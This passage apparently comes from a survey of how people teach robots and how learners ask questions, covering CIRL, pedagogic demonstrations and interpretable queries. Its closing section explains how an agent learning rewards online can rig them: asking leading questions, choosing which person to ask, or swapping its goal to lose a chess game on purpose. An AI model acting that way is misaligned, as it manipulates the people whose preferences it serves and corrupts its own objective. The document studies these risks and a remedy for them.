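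Even people who know the target exactly seldom find the best examples. In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) asked 80 people to teach a program to recognise a type of cartoon face. One type was an angry face, in which only the brows and mouth mattered out of 16 features. Four examples are enough to teach this rule:

1. An angry face.
2. Another angry face with the 14 irrelevant features reversed.
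3. The second face with only its brows changed, so that it is no longer angry.
4. The second face with only its mouth changed, so that it is no longer angry.

The screen highlighted the relevant features, and the researchers offered extra pay for the best result with the fewest examples. Only 17 of the 80 people gave examples that identified the rule they were teaching, and only one did so with the fewest possible. Another 80 people received step-by-step instructions based on the ideal method. Of these, 41 gave examples that identified the rule, 17 of them with the fewest possible. When the researchers tested the program after the ideal number of examples, its average accuracy was 82% if its teachers had received the instructions and 39% if they had not.

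People who learn to teach a robot well may not keep the skill. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), guidance helped novices give a robot good demonstrations, but they retained little of the improvement once the guidance stopped.

Some teaching that looks poor may suit a different kind of learner. Khan and colleagues had 31 people teach a robot which everyday objects a person can pick up with one hand. They first arranged photographs of the objects from least to most graspable. A learner that knew this order would have needed only the two photographs on either side of the line between graspable and not graspable, but nobody started near that line. Twenty people started with the most graspable object and six with the least graspable. They used about eight examples on average. The robot followed movement with its gaze but did not learn, so the participants had no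 feedback to adapt to.

Starting with clear cases makes sense if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. Khan and colleagues consider a learner that sees one graspable object and one that isn't, then picks at random from all the rules that fit both. Its expected error is:

error = ((a − ½)² + (½ − b)² + c) / (2 × (a − b + c))

Here a and b are the positions of the two objects on a graspability scale from 0 to 1, with the dividing line at ½, and c is the total difference between the objects on irrelevant features such as colour. With no irrelevant features (c = 0), two objects very close to the line reduce the error to almost zero, while the two most extreme objects leave it at 25%. The result changes if there is one irrelevant feature on which the objects differ by a third of the scale, the average for two random objects. The pair near the line then leaves an error of about 50%, no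 better than guessing, because almost all the rules that still fit are about the irrelevant feature. The extreme pair leaves an error of 31%.

*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) cites experiments in which people taught simple concepts to other people almost optimally. But in another experiment, people failed to teach simple learning programs to follow a trail across a grid of nine squares. People may therefore be trying to teach programs as they would teach another person.

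A teacher who doesn't know the learner can test it. Sixteen of the people given no instructions in Cakmak and Thomaz's study said they did this, and some presented a new face only when the program had answered "Not sure". *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2023) describes a teaching program that tests its student systematically, which makes the program an active learner whose queries are about the student. In each round, the program chooses a starting point on a simulated road, watches the student drive from there, infers what the student currently values, and then chooses the next demonstration.

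### A game with one shared reward function

Most people who teach a robot care more about what the robot does afterwards than about how accurately it has learned a rule. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) therefore combines teaching, asking and acting in a single game, known as CIRL, between a person and a robot. A parameter θ describes what the person wants, such as which meal to cook. At the start, only the person learns θ, but both players know the prior probability of each value. In each turn, both see the current state of the world, choose an action, and see what the other has chosen. They then receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total reward. The designer can choose to give later rewards less weight in that total.

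Neither the person nor the robot gets extra reward for teaching or asking. The person has a reason to teach because a robot that understands θ will get more reward for both of them later. The robot has a reason to ask whenever a question's value of information exceeds the reward lost by asking. Although they share a reward, the robot learns to satisfy the person's desires rather than adopt them. If someone wants coffee every morning, the robot should learn to make coffee for that person without wanting any itself.

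The usual alternative is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a robot watches a person and works out which reward function would explain their behaviour. IRL assumes that the person is simply doing the task well. But someone who makes coffee efficiently doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate. A good teacher would take the time to show both, and a good learner might ask what a button does.

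Games in which both players have private information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the other might have seen. In CIRL, only θ is private, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can turn the game into a problem with one decision-maker. This decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. Each turn, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup." The person follows the rule, and the coordinator updates a belief about θ from what the person does.

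Any pair of strategies in the game has an equivalent in the coordinator's problem that earns the same total reward. The robot can therefore play optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ, without remembering how it arrived at that belief.

If the person has 5 possible actions and might want any of 10 meals, the coordinator still has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, rules to choose from. With 4 possible robot actions, that makes about 39 million combinations in every turn. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching through the rules. Each plan their program considers specifies how the robot would respond to each of the person's actions, so the program can calculate the person's best action for each meal directly. That leaves only the robot's 4 actions to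 search in each turn. The method also works for people who make mistakes, provided the program is given a model of how the probability of each action depends on its value.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show why a person might deliberately do a task slightly worse than they could. A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and the game ends.

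A person who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item is worth more. If θ is 0.49, that means two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour infers that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It does best by acting as if θ were 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that the two items are worth the same and makes 50 of each.

| The person makes | Value | The robot makes | Value | Total |
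|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 by making one of each, but gains 4.1 because the robot then makes a better choice. This works even though the robot expects the person to act as if the robot weren't there.

A person with θ below 0.5 gets a total of 92 × (1 − θ) by making two staples and 51 by making one of each. The totals are equal when θ is 41/92, or about 0.446, which is the lower limit for making one of each. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.554. At the equilibrium, everyone between these limits makes one of each. The robot's response is still the right one, because the average θ in this range is 0.5.

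The example proves that an expert demonstration isn't always the best way to teach, but in this game only the 11% of people who are nearly indifferent gain from changing their behaviour. The robot already responds correctly to everyone else's ordinary choice, so the total, averaged over all values of θ, rises only from 69 to about 69.3.

### Instructive demonstrations on a grid

The researchers also tested a larger problem in which a robot moved around a grid. Some areas of the grid were worth more than others, and the reward function was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features. In the first half of each game, a simulated person steered the robot. The robot used IRL to estimate the weights, then started the second half from a random place and moved by itself.

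The simulated person gave two kinds of demonstration. In the expert demonstrations, the person collected as much reward as possible. In one example, that meant going straight to the best area and staying there, so the robot learned where that area was but little else. In the instructive demonstrations, the person gave up some reward to make the demonstration more representative of the whole reward function. In the same example, the person visited both valuable areas, and the robot's estimate was much closer to the truth.

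Across 500 random reward functions, the instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures (p < 0.0001), including regret, with both 3 and 10 features. On the other two measures, which compared the learned reward function with the true one, the advantage was larger with 3 features. The teacher in these tests was a program that knew the true weights and how the robot learned, so the results show what skilled teaching could achieve. The unguided people in Cakmak and Thomaz's study lacked the program's knowledge of the learner and its ability to calculate the best examples.

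Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then varied how rational the robot assumed the person to be. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, because any path is equally likely under every reward function. If the robot expects perfect behaviour, the person cannot show it which of the many reward functions with the same best path is right. Regret was lowest when the robot expected the person to be good at the task but not perfect, because it could then use the person's small detours to infer the reward function.

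### An agent that expects to be taught

The robot on the grid did not treat the demonstration as teaching. If it had, it could have considered why the person chose this demonstration over the alternatives. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that reasons in this way. The "pedagogic" person chooses actions partly for their effect on the robot's belief, and the "pragmatic" robot takes this into account when it interprets those actions.

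In one example, the person wants soup, but the robot's best guess is salad. Only the salad needs chopped spinach. In the second turn, the person waits instead of adding spinach. A robot using ordinary IRL assumes that people act as if the robot already knew the recipe. It therefore doesn't infer from the pause that the person wants soup, and it fails to finish the right meal. Given the same pause, the pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make that clear, so it switches to soup and finishes the right meal.

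The researchers then simulated a kitchen with four possible recipes. The table shows how often each pair cooked the right one. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the best action.

| The person's reliability | Expert person, IRL robot | Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

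The pedagogic person and pragmatic robot succeeded more than twice as often at β = 5. But both players differ between the pairs in the table, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the person's teaching and how much from the robot's interpretation. The simulated people also behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot's model predicted.

Even two perfectly rational players can misunderstand each other. Suppose a person can ask a robot for a blue or a red object by pressing a blue or a red button. It seems natural for the blue button to mean the blue object, but the opposite convention works just as well if both players expect it. If they expect different conventions, the robot fetches the wrong object every time. The best pair of strategies in CIRL assumes the players could agree on everything before the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left how they would reach agreement to future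 work.

### Which mistake is safer?

A robot may not know whether a person is teaching it or just doing the task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares the two ways the robot could be wrong. A literal person just does the task, and a literal robot assumes that people do this. A pedagogic person chooses actions that will inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that people do this.

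In one example, a robot must learn whether it may walk on the grass. It watches a person who can reach a goal equally quickly over grass or pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both use the pavement.

Suppose the robot initially gives a 50% chance that the grass is forbidden, then sees the person use the pavement. A literal robot becomes 67% sure that the grass is forbidden, whereas a pedagogic robot becomes certain of it. If the person was teaching, the literal robot leans towards the right answer but is less sure than it could be, while the pedagogic robot may be certain of something false if the person was just walking.

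Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every game where the players share a payoff. From best to worst, the pairs rank as follows, though neighbouring pairs may tie:

1. Pedagogic robot, pedagogic person
2. Literal robot, pedagogic person
3. Literal robot, literal person
4. Pedagogic robot, literal person

The proof takes three steps. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a pedagogic robot as with a literal one, because the pedagogic robot's strategy is the best response to a pedagogic person. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person by definition does no worse than a literal person. A literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one, because the literal robot's strategy is the best response to a literal person. A literal robot is therefore the safer choice when the designer doesn't know which kind of person it will meet, though a pedagogic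 robot can do better if its model of the person is right.

They checked this with data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved through small grids of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or lost them 2 points, which made eight possible reward functions. In half of the conditions, people only had to score points. In the other half, they also earned a bonus based on how well another person did after watching them. These people often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles to show which colours were safe.

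As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who weren't trying to teach. But the literal robot inferred the reward function slightly more accurately than the pedagogic robot even when people were trying to teach, which the theory doesn't predict. That difference was not statistically significant, and the participants thought they were teaching a person rather than a robot. Still, the test seemed to favor the pedagogic robot, because its model came from cognitive science and its settings had been chosen to match these same demonstrations.

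Part of the explanation is that people differ. The pedagogic model better described only 70% of the people who were asked to teach, while the literal model better described 89.7% of those who were not. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture of teachers, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's barely changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so real people must also have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways.

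### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried giving the robot a more accurate model of people, one in which people sometimes choose their next step to teach and sometimes just to score points. This model predicted the demonstrations much better than models in which people always do one or the other, but it did not improve the robot's guesses about the reward function.

They use a small constructed case to show how this can happen. Suppose there are three paths, and a robot wants to infer from a person's path whether they want A or B. In nine walks, the people who wanted A took the left path twice and the middle path once. Those who wanted B took the middle path twice and the right path four times. Two models of their behaviour make these predictions:

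| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, person wants A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, person wants B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, person wants A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 2, person wants B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 predicts people's paths better than model 2 and makes the observed walks four times as probable. But the left and right paths reveal the person's goal under either model, so only the middle path is ambiguous. For someone on the middle path, model 1 gives A and B equal chances, while model 2 gives B a probability of 2/3. Two of the three people on that path wanted B, so model 2 makes better inferences overall. Designers who choose a response model by how well it predicts people's answers could likewise end up with one that is worse at inferring their preferences.

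*Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018) also found that a mixture can help when people answer an agent's questions. It considers a system that looks for a word the user has in mind by asking whether other words are relevant to it. A user who wants to steer the system may say yes to a barely relevant word because a yes will lead to better suggestions next. Unlike the teacher in Wang and colleagues' analysis, this user doesn't always answer truthfully.

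A system that recognises steering can learn more from each answer. Suppose it can recommend only two restaurants, which have nothing in common, and the user says yes to the first. An ordinary learner learns nothing about the second. A learner that expects perfect steering can treat the yes as a comparison and infer that the user prefers the first, because the user would otherwise have said no to steer it to the second.

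In simulations, users who chose their answers to steer the system helped it even when it treated those answers as truthful, and helped it more when it was designed for steering. But a system designed for steering did much worse when the simulated user answered truthfully. Peltola and colleagues therefore built a version that allows for both kinds of user and estimates from the answers how much the user is steering. With each kind of user, it did about as well as a system designed for that kind.

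They then asked ten university students and researchers to help the system find 20 target words, chosen from a list of only 20. The version that considered both explanations found relevant words faster than the one that took answers at face value, and the difference was significant after 12 questions (p < 0.01). This is evidence that some people steer and that an agent can benefit from allowing for it. But the participants knew their job was to help the system as quickly as possible, so the study doesn't show how often people steer in ordinary use. It also didn't include a version that always expected steering, the assumption that failed in Milli and Dragan's data.

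Milli and Dragan suggest focusing on robots that are easier to teach, which may mean simpler ones. People could then learn how the robot interprets them, instead of the robot guessing how each person teaches. Cakmak and Thomaz's study took this approach by giving people instructions that described what a useful example looked like for one particular learner. With these instructions, more than twice as many people taught it the right rule.

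## What do an agent's questions tell the person who answers them?

People who teach a robot need to know what it has already learned so they can decide what to teach next and when to stop. The robot's questions give them some evidence. If a robot arm asks whether to carry a plate close to the table or high above it, the person will probably conclude that the robot doesn't know how high to carry plates.

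That evidence can also mislead. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that knows it should stack the dishes but not how high to carry them, and that picks its questions by information gain. In one question, the robot presents two motions. The first stays low and stacks the dishes, while the second stays high and leaves them unstacked. The answer helps the robot learn about height, but because the motions differ in both height and stacking, the person concludes that the robot understands neither.

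Information gain isn't always higher for questions like this. If the robot already knows that the person cares about stacking, the unstacked dishes make the answer easier to predict. Suppose the difference in height is worth 4 units one way or the other, like the difference between the long and short drafts. If both motions stack the dishes, the answer provides 0.87 bits. If only one does, and stacking is worth another 4 units, the answer provides 0.31 bits. A robot that maximises information gain will choose the question where both motions stack the dishes, if the pool contains it. But the robot in Habibian's experiments with real people chose from only 100 to 200 random pairs of motions, and random pairs usually differ in several ways.

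### What a person infers from a question

To avoid misleading people, the robot needs a model of how they interpret its questions. Habibian and colleagues build one in four steps:

1. The robot summarises what it has learned. It works out the best motion for each reward function it considers plausible, then calculates the average and the spread (standard deviation) of each feature across those motions. A small spread means that the robot is confident about that feature.
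2. The person watches the two motions in a question and notices the average and spread of each feature.
3. The person assumes that questions reflect what the robot has learned. The better a question matches a possible state of the robot's knowledge, the more probable the person considers that state.
4. The person combines the last few questions using Bayes' rule and forgets the earlier ones.

Suppose all the robot's candidate motions stack the dishes perfectly, but their heights average 0.5 with a spread of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares three possible questions with what the robot knows. Stacking error is how far the dishes end up from the stack, and mismatch is the distance between the question's four numbers and the robot's.

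| The two motions | Stacking error: average, spread | Height: average, spread | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One low and stacked, one high and unstacked | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.57 |
| One low and one high, both stacked | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0 |
| Both at medium height, both stacked | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.3 |

The first question makes the robot look unsure about both features, and the last makes it look sure about both. Only the middle question accurately shows what the robot has learned.

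Each misleading question can further lower a person's estimate of what the robot has learned. Suppose a person initially gives a 50% chance that the robot has learned to stack, and each misleading question is three times as likely to come from a robot that hasn't learned as from one that has. The person's estimate falls to 25% after one such question and below 4% after three.

### Balancing what the robot learns and what the person learns

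A robot could use this model to choose whichever question best reveals what it knows, but the answer might not teach it much. If its spread in height has fallen to 0.05, the best match is a pair of motions only 0.1 apart, which the person can hardly tell apart. Habibian and colleagues therefore combine the two aims:

score = information gain + λ × (probability that the person gives to the robot's actual state of knowledge)

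The number λ sets how much weight the robot puts on informing the person. With λ = 0, the robot considers only information gain.

Suppose λ is 1 and the robot is choosing between two questions. The first has an information gain of 0.8 and would lead the person to give the robot's actual state a probability of 0.1. The second has a gain of 0.3 and would lead the person to give that state a probability of 0.5. The first question scores higher, 0.9 to 0.8. Later, when the robot has learned most of what it needs, the gains might be only 0.08 and 0.03. If the probabilities haven't changed, the second question now scores higher, 0.53 to 0.18.

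This shift happens because the robot has a fixed set of possible questions, and once it can predict all the answers, the information gain from asking is zero. The part of the score about the person's understanding doesn't shrink in this way, so it eventually determines which question the robot asks. Habibian and colleagues' proof assumes that the person's preferences never change and that every answer is consistent with them.

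Once the robot has no uncertainty left, it shows two motions that both match what it has learned. Identical options were a flaw in volume removal, but here they show the person what the robot has learned. This is useful because a robot can be confident and wrong, for example if the person answered several questions incorrectly or has since changed their mind.

### Can people read the questions?

Habibian and colleagues first tested their model in an online survey. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched videos of a robot arm asking about three preferences: its height, its distance from a ball, and whether it should end above a bowl. After every three questions, they rated how well the robot understood each preference, from 1 (completely unsure) to 5 (fully understood).

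| What the robot was unsure about | Height | Ball | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height only | 2.71 | 4.67 | 4.15 |
| Height and ball | 2.22 | 2.17 | 3.57 |

On average, people correctly identified what the robot did and didn't know. However, the robot chose all of these questions purely to reveal its knowledge, so the survey shows that people can interpret such questions, but it doesn't show that they misread other kinds. A second survey of 50 people found no significant difference between questions that covered all the preferences at once and questions that covered one at a time, but there were only three preferences to keep track of.

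The researchers then compared four selection rules in simulations with 100 users, who each answered 20 questions. The table shows the results for the robot arm. The person's error is the gap between what the robot had learned and what the simulated person thought it had learned.

| Selection rule | Person's error | Robot's regret | "I don't know" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.69 | 0.02 | 9% |
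| Information gain | 0.73 | below 0.01 | 30% |
| Revealing only | 0.37 | 0.02 | 18% |
| Combined (λ = 1) | 0.39 | below 0.01 | 33% |

The simulated people learned no more about the robot's learning from questions chosen by information gain than from random ones. With purely revealing questions, the robot learned no more than it did from random ones. The combined rule brought the person's error nearly as low as revealing questions did and matched information gain on regret. But its questions were about as hard to answer as those chosen by information gain, and harder than random or revealing ones. Raising λ to 10 reduced the person's error to 0.33 but increased regret from 0.001 to 0.008.

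When the simulated people remembered only the latest question, their understanding of the robot didn't improve as the questions went on, but remembering three was enough for the method to work.

These simulated people interpreted questions exactly as the robot's model assumed. So the results show that informing the person doesn't have to slow the robot down, but they can't show that real people would be equally well informed.

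### Two studies with a real robot

Ten people then taught a Fetch robot arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects. They did each task twice, answering eight questions chosen by information gain one time and eight chosen by the combined rule the other. They rated the combined rule's questions as easier to answer (5.40 against 4.12 on a seven-point scale), more revealing (5.22 against 3.12), and more focused on the parts of the task that the robot was unsure about (4.97 against 3.72). They were about equally satisfied with the behaviour the robot learned under each method.

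In the 2021 preprint, the text and table give different F values for these results. An F value compares the difference between two conditions with the variation in the ratings. The text gives 27.81 for how revealing the questions were and 10.55 for how focused they were, while the table swaps the two values. In the version that Habibian and colleagues published in 2022, the table matches the text. Both differences between conditions are statistically significant either way.

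More seriously, these F values have 78 degrees of freedom, far more than ten people can provide. The analysis must have counted several ratings from each person as separate observations, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

The second study tested whether ten new people could use what the questions revealed. In one task, the robot had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on, and whether to place it at the front or the back. The researchers secretly prevented it from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 questions, people rated from 1 to 7 how well the robot had learned each preference.

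When the robot chose its questions by information gain, people were unsure whether it had learned each part of the task. They rated its learning at 4.50 for the shelf and 4.15 for the position, although it had learned both. When it used the combined rule, they rated it at 6.05 and 6.60, and they recognised that it hadn't learned which cup to pick up. The published table doesn't show how strongly they recognised this, because its row for the cup repeats the scores for another question.

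### Deciding when to stop

In the other task, people taught the robot to stack dishes by answering up to 12 questions, and could stop whenever they thought it was ready to work alone. The robot was typically ready after two to four questions. People stopped after about six when it used the combined rule, but nobody stopped before the limit when it used information gain.

The two rules learn about equally fast, but people answered about six more questions when the robot chose questions by information gain, because they couldn't tell that it was ready. An efficient rule for choosing questions saves little effort if people keep answering after the robot has learned enough.

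The robot could solve this problem in simpler ways. It could stop by itself once further questions have little value, as in Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule, or play its best motion after every answer and ask whether it is good enough. The study tested neither, so it doesn't show that revealing questions are the best way to help people decide.

The researchers' hand-designed model of the person is also a guess, and it leaves out the person's own answers. Someone who has just answered three questions about height probably expects the robot to have learned something from them, whatever it asks next. Some participants were unsure how to answer when one motion had the right height and the other stacked the dishes correctly. Habibian and colleagues suggest that a question can vary several features when the aim is to reveal what the robot knows, but should vary only one when the aim is to learn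 from the answer.

### Previewing what the robot will do

Questions are only one way for a robot to show what it has learned. In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) distinguish between implicit and explicit communication. Communication is implicit when people draw conclusions from the robot's questions and behaviour, and explicit when the robot uses signals such as a display that highlights what it has learned.

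A robot can preview its behaviour in situations where nobody has taught it. Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, describe earlier experiments in which previews improved people's teaching only if they showed how far the robot's learning generalised. Previews from places where the person had already taught the robot made no significant difference.

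In their own study, 26 people taught a simulated robot to cross a grid. After each set of five demonstrations, some of them saw five sample runs, with successes and failures in the same proportion as across the whole grid. For example, if the robot would succeed from 80% of starting points, they saw four successes and one failure. Seeing the samples improved the robot's performance, teaching efficiency, and people's understanding of the robot. Most participants rated their experience with robotics at the midpoint of the scale or higher, so beginners might respond differently.

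*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested previews on a real robot arm doing tasks such as folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer. The operator wears a headset that shows where the gripper will move over the next 1.5 seconds, and can take over before a mistake happens. While the operator is in control, the program keeps planning and the headset keeps showing the plans. The program then treats each rejected plan and the operator's movement as a pairwise comparison, so it learns from preferences without asking a question.

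In the main tests, the robot succeeded 70.3% of the time on average with this system, compared with 44.0% when an operator corrected it without a preview and it only imitated the corrections. Those two setups differed in both the preview and the training method. A further test with few initial demonstrations separated the effects of the two. The table shows success rates averaged over four tasks.

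| Corrections | Robot imitates the corrections | Robot learns from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Without a preview | 37% | 31% |
| With a preview | 40% | 54% |
| A mixture of both | 52% | 12% |

The preview mattered little when the robot only imitated the corrections, but a lot when it learned from comparisons. Simple imitation did almost as well as the best combination when two fifths of the correction sessions used a preview and the rest didn't. Each result comes from only five correction sessions, and the experiment did not compare many operators. The experiment shows that corrections made with a preview can be valuable training data, but not how often ordinary users would notice a mistake in time.

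Seeing a robot's intentions more clearly may not be enough to help people judge when to correct it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. They could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they thought it was making a mistake. For some of them, the robot exaggerated its movements to make its target obvious early. This did not significantly improve their judgment of when to correct it, although with ten people in each condition the study could have missed a modest effect.

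The robot's accuracy mattered more. One version would have placed 25% of the shapes correctly without help, and the other 75%. People failed to correct 11.3% of the worse robot's mistakes but only 2.8% of the better robot's. Over 64 placements, that is about five missed mistakes compared with fewer than one. People also made unnecessary corrections to 9.8% of the better robot's successful placements, compared with 2.0% of the worse robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and are more lenient with an incompetent one. A robot that interprets silence as approval would therefore treat more of its mistakes as correct when it performs poorly.

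### Saying what it has learned

An agent can also state its conclusions in words. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025), 150 people taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle. In one condition, people described what they meant to teach, and a language model compared this with what the robot had learned. For example, someone might try to teach "different shapes and colors" with three pieces that have three colours but only two shapes. The robot learns only the colour rule, and the feedback reflects the mismatch. People taught better with this feedback than with feedback about the robot's performance alone or no feedback.

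In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people correct the agent's conclusions directly. Their program uses a language model to find ten named features for a subject, such as emotional depth for films, and learns how much each person values them. Each time a person chooses between two options, it displays up to three conclusions, such as "You aren't into action intensity." In one version, people confirm or remove each conclusion. In another, they can change its strength on a five-level scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

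The researchers tested the program on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449. Each person made 20 choices. The table shows how much the corrections improved predictions of choices the program hadn't trained on, compared with the same program without corrections.

| How people corrected the conclusions | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
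| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Corrections helped most when the program had seen only a few choices. As it saw more, the version without corrections caught up. The program didn't choose its pairs based on earlier answers, but Wojtowicz and colleagues name doing so as a next step. A system that also did this could ask about whatever remained unclear after a person had corrected its conclusions.

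In all four cases, people preferred the summaries of their tastes that used their corrections, including the case in which the corrections didn't improve the predictions. They also rated that version's predictions as more accurate. The researchers adjusted the model's settings after the sessions to measure accuracy, so the ratings and the accuracy figures don't describe exactly the same model. Even so, people's approval of what an agent says about them is weak evidence that it has learned their preferences correctly.

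## Can the choice of questions distort what is learned?

An agent's choice of questions can distort what it learns in three ways. If some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, the agent may have an incentive to steer the person's answer toward those. A question can also create a preference the person didn't have. Finally, answers to chosen questions are an unrepresentative sample, which can mislead an agent whose model of the person is wrong.

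### Can an agent steer its own belief?

Suppose again that an agent is 60% sure its user wants A rather than B, and that the user answers its question correctly 80% of the time. A is also much easier to deliver, so the agent would get more reward if the user turned out to want A.

The agent expects to hear "A" with a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, which would raise its belief in A to 85.7%. It expects to hear "B" with a probability of 0.44, which would lower its belief to 27.3%. On average, its belief after the question will be:

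0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.60

This is exactly where it started, and the same holds for any question and any hypothesis h:

sum over answers of P(answer) × P(h | answer) = sum over answers of P(h and answer) = P(h)

The agent can't choose a question that it expects to raise its belief on average, although it can choose one that will probably raise its belief a little but might lower it a lot.

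The argument assumes that the agent interprets the answers correctly. Suppose it can also ask a leading question, "You'd like A, wouldn't you?" People who want A say yes 95% of the time, and people who want B say yes 60% of the time. An agent that knows these rates will raise its belief that the person wants A from 60% to only 70% after a yes, and lower it to 16% after a no. Weighted by how likely each answer is, the average is still 60%.

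But suppose the designer fixed the learning rule in advance to treat every answer as 80% reliable, while the part of the agent that plans its actions can predict people's actual answers. The agent will hear yes 81% of the time, and its average belief after the leading question will be 75%, which gives it a reason to ask leading questions.

### Choosing whom to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. In their framework, a learning rule gives the probability of each reward function after any complete record of what the agent did and observed. They define two ways in which a rule can go wrong:

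- A rule is riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function that it expects, on average, to end up with.
- A rule is influenceable if the reward function depends on what the agent does, and not only on facts about the environment that the agent discovers.

Every riggable rule is influenceable, but some influenceable rules aren't riggable. In the paper's example, a child choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor accepts the answer of whichever parent they ask. Banking is worth 10 if the answer is "banker", and medicine is worth 1 if the answer is "doctor".

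| What the child believes | What changes if the child asks the other parent | Learning rule |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but each answer is equally likely | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | The answer, if the parents disagree, but not the chance of each answer | Influenceable but not riggable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The answer, in a direction the child can predict | Riggable |

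In the last case, the child asks the mother and gets 10 points. The child would still ask her if asking lost the child 1 point, because the remaining 9 points are better than the 1 point from asking the father. The child learns nothing, since it already knew both answers.

Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated agents on a version of this problem. The agent had to walk across a small grid to ask a parent, and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking. Without an answer, its learning rule gave each career a probability of 50%, so it went straight for the banker's money, which the rule scored as 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function, this scored −0.1, while acting on the answer it could already predict would have scored 0.9.

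When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother to hear her answer before it collected the money. It earned 9.5, but would have earned 9.9 by going directly to the money. It took the detour because its learning rule counted only answers it had heard, even though the detour made it worse off under both reward functions.

An unriggable rule can still leave an agent with bad incentives. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent will play in a chess game, and the agent's goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that its goal will be for the other side to win. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the rule is still unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

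These small examples prove that such incentives can exist, but they don't show how often trained systems act on them. An agent that chooses questions only by information gain doesn't have this incentive, since its score doesn't depend on which answer would be more convenient. The danger arises when the agent chooses questions to increase its own reward. The CIRL game avoids this danger in theory, because the person's preferences are fixed before the game starts and the robot updates its belief correctly.

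### Fixing the target in advance

Armstrong and colleagues' main remedy is to define the reward function by what the person would have said if the agent had followed some fixed default behaviour. In their analogy, an agent that must maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now can write its own message and put it inside. It gains nothing by doing so if its goal is instead the reward function the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on.

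On the grid, the default was to walk to the mother, so her answer defined the right career. When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It averaged 5.2 under the reward it learned from him, but only 2.45 when scored by the mother's answers. The agent with the counterfactual goal earned 5.0.

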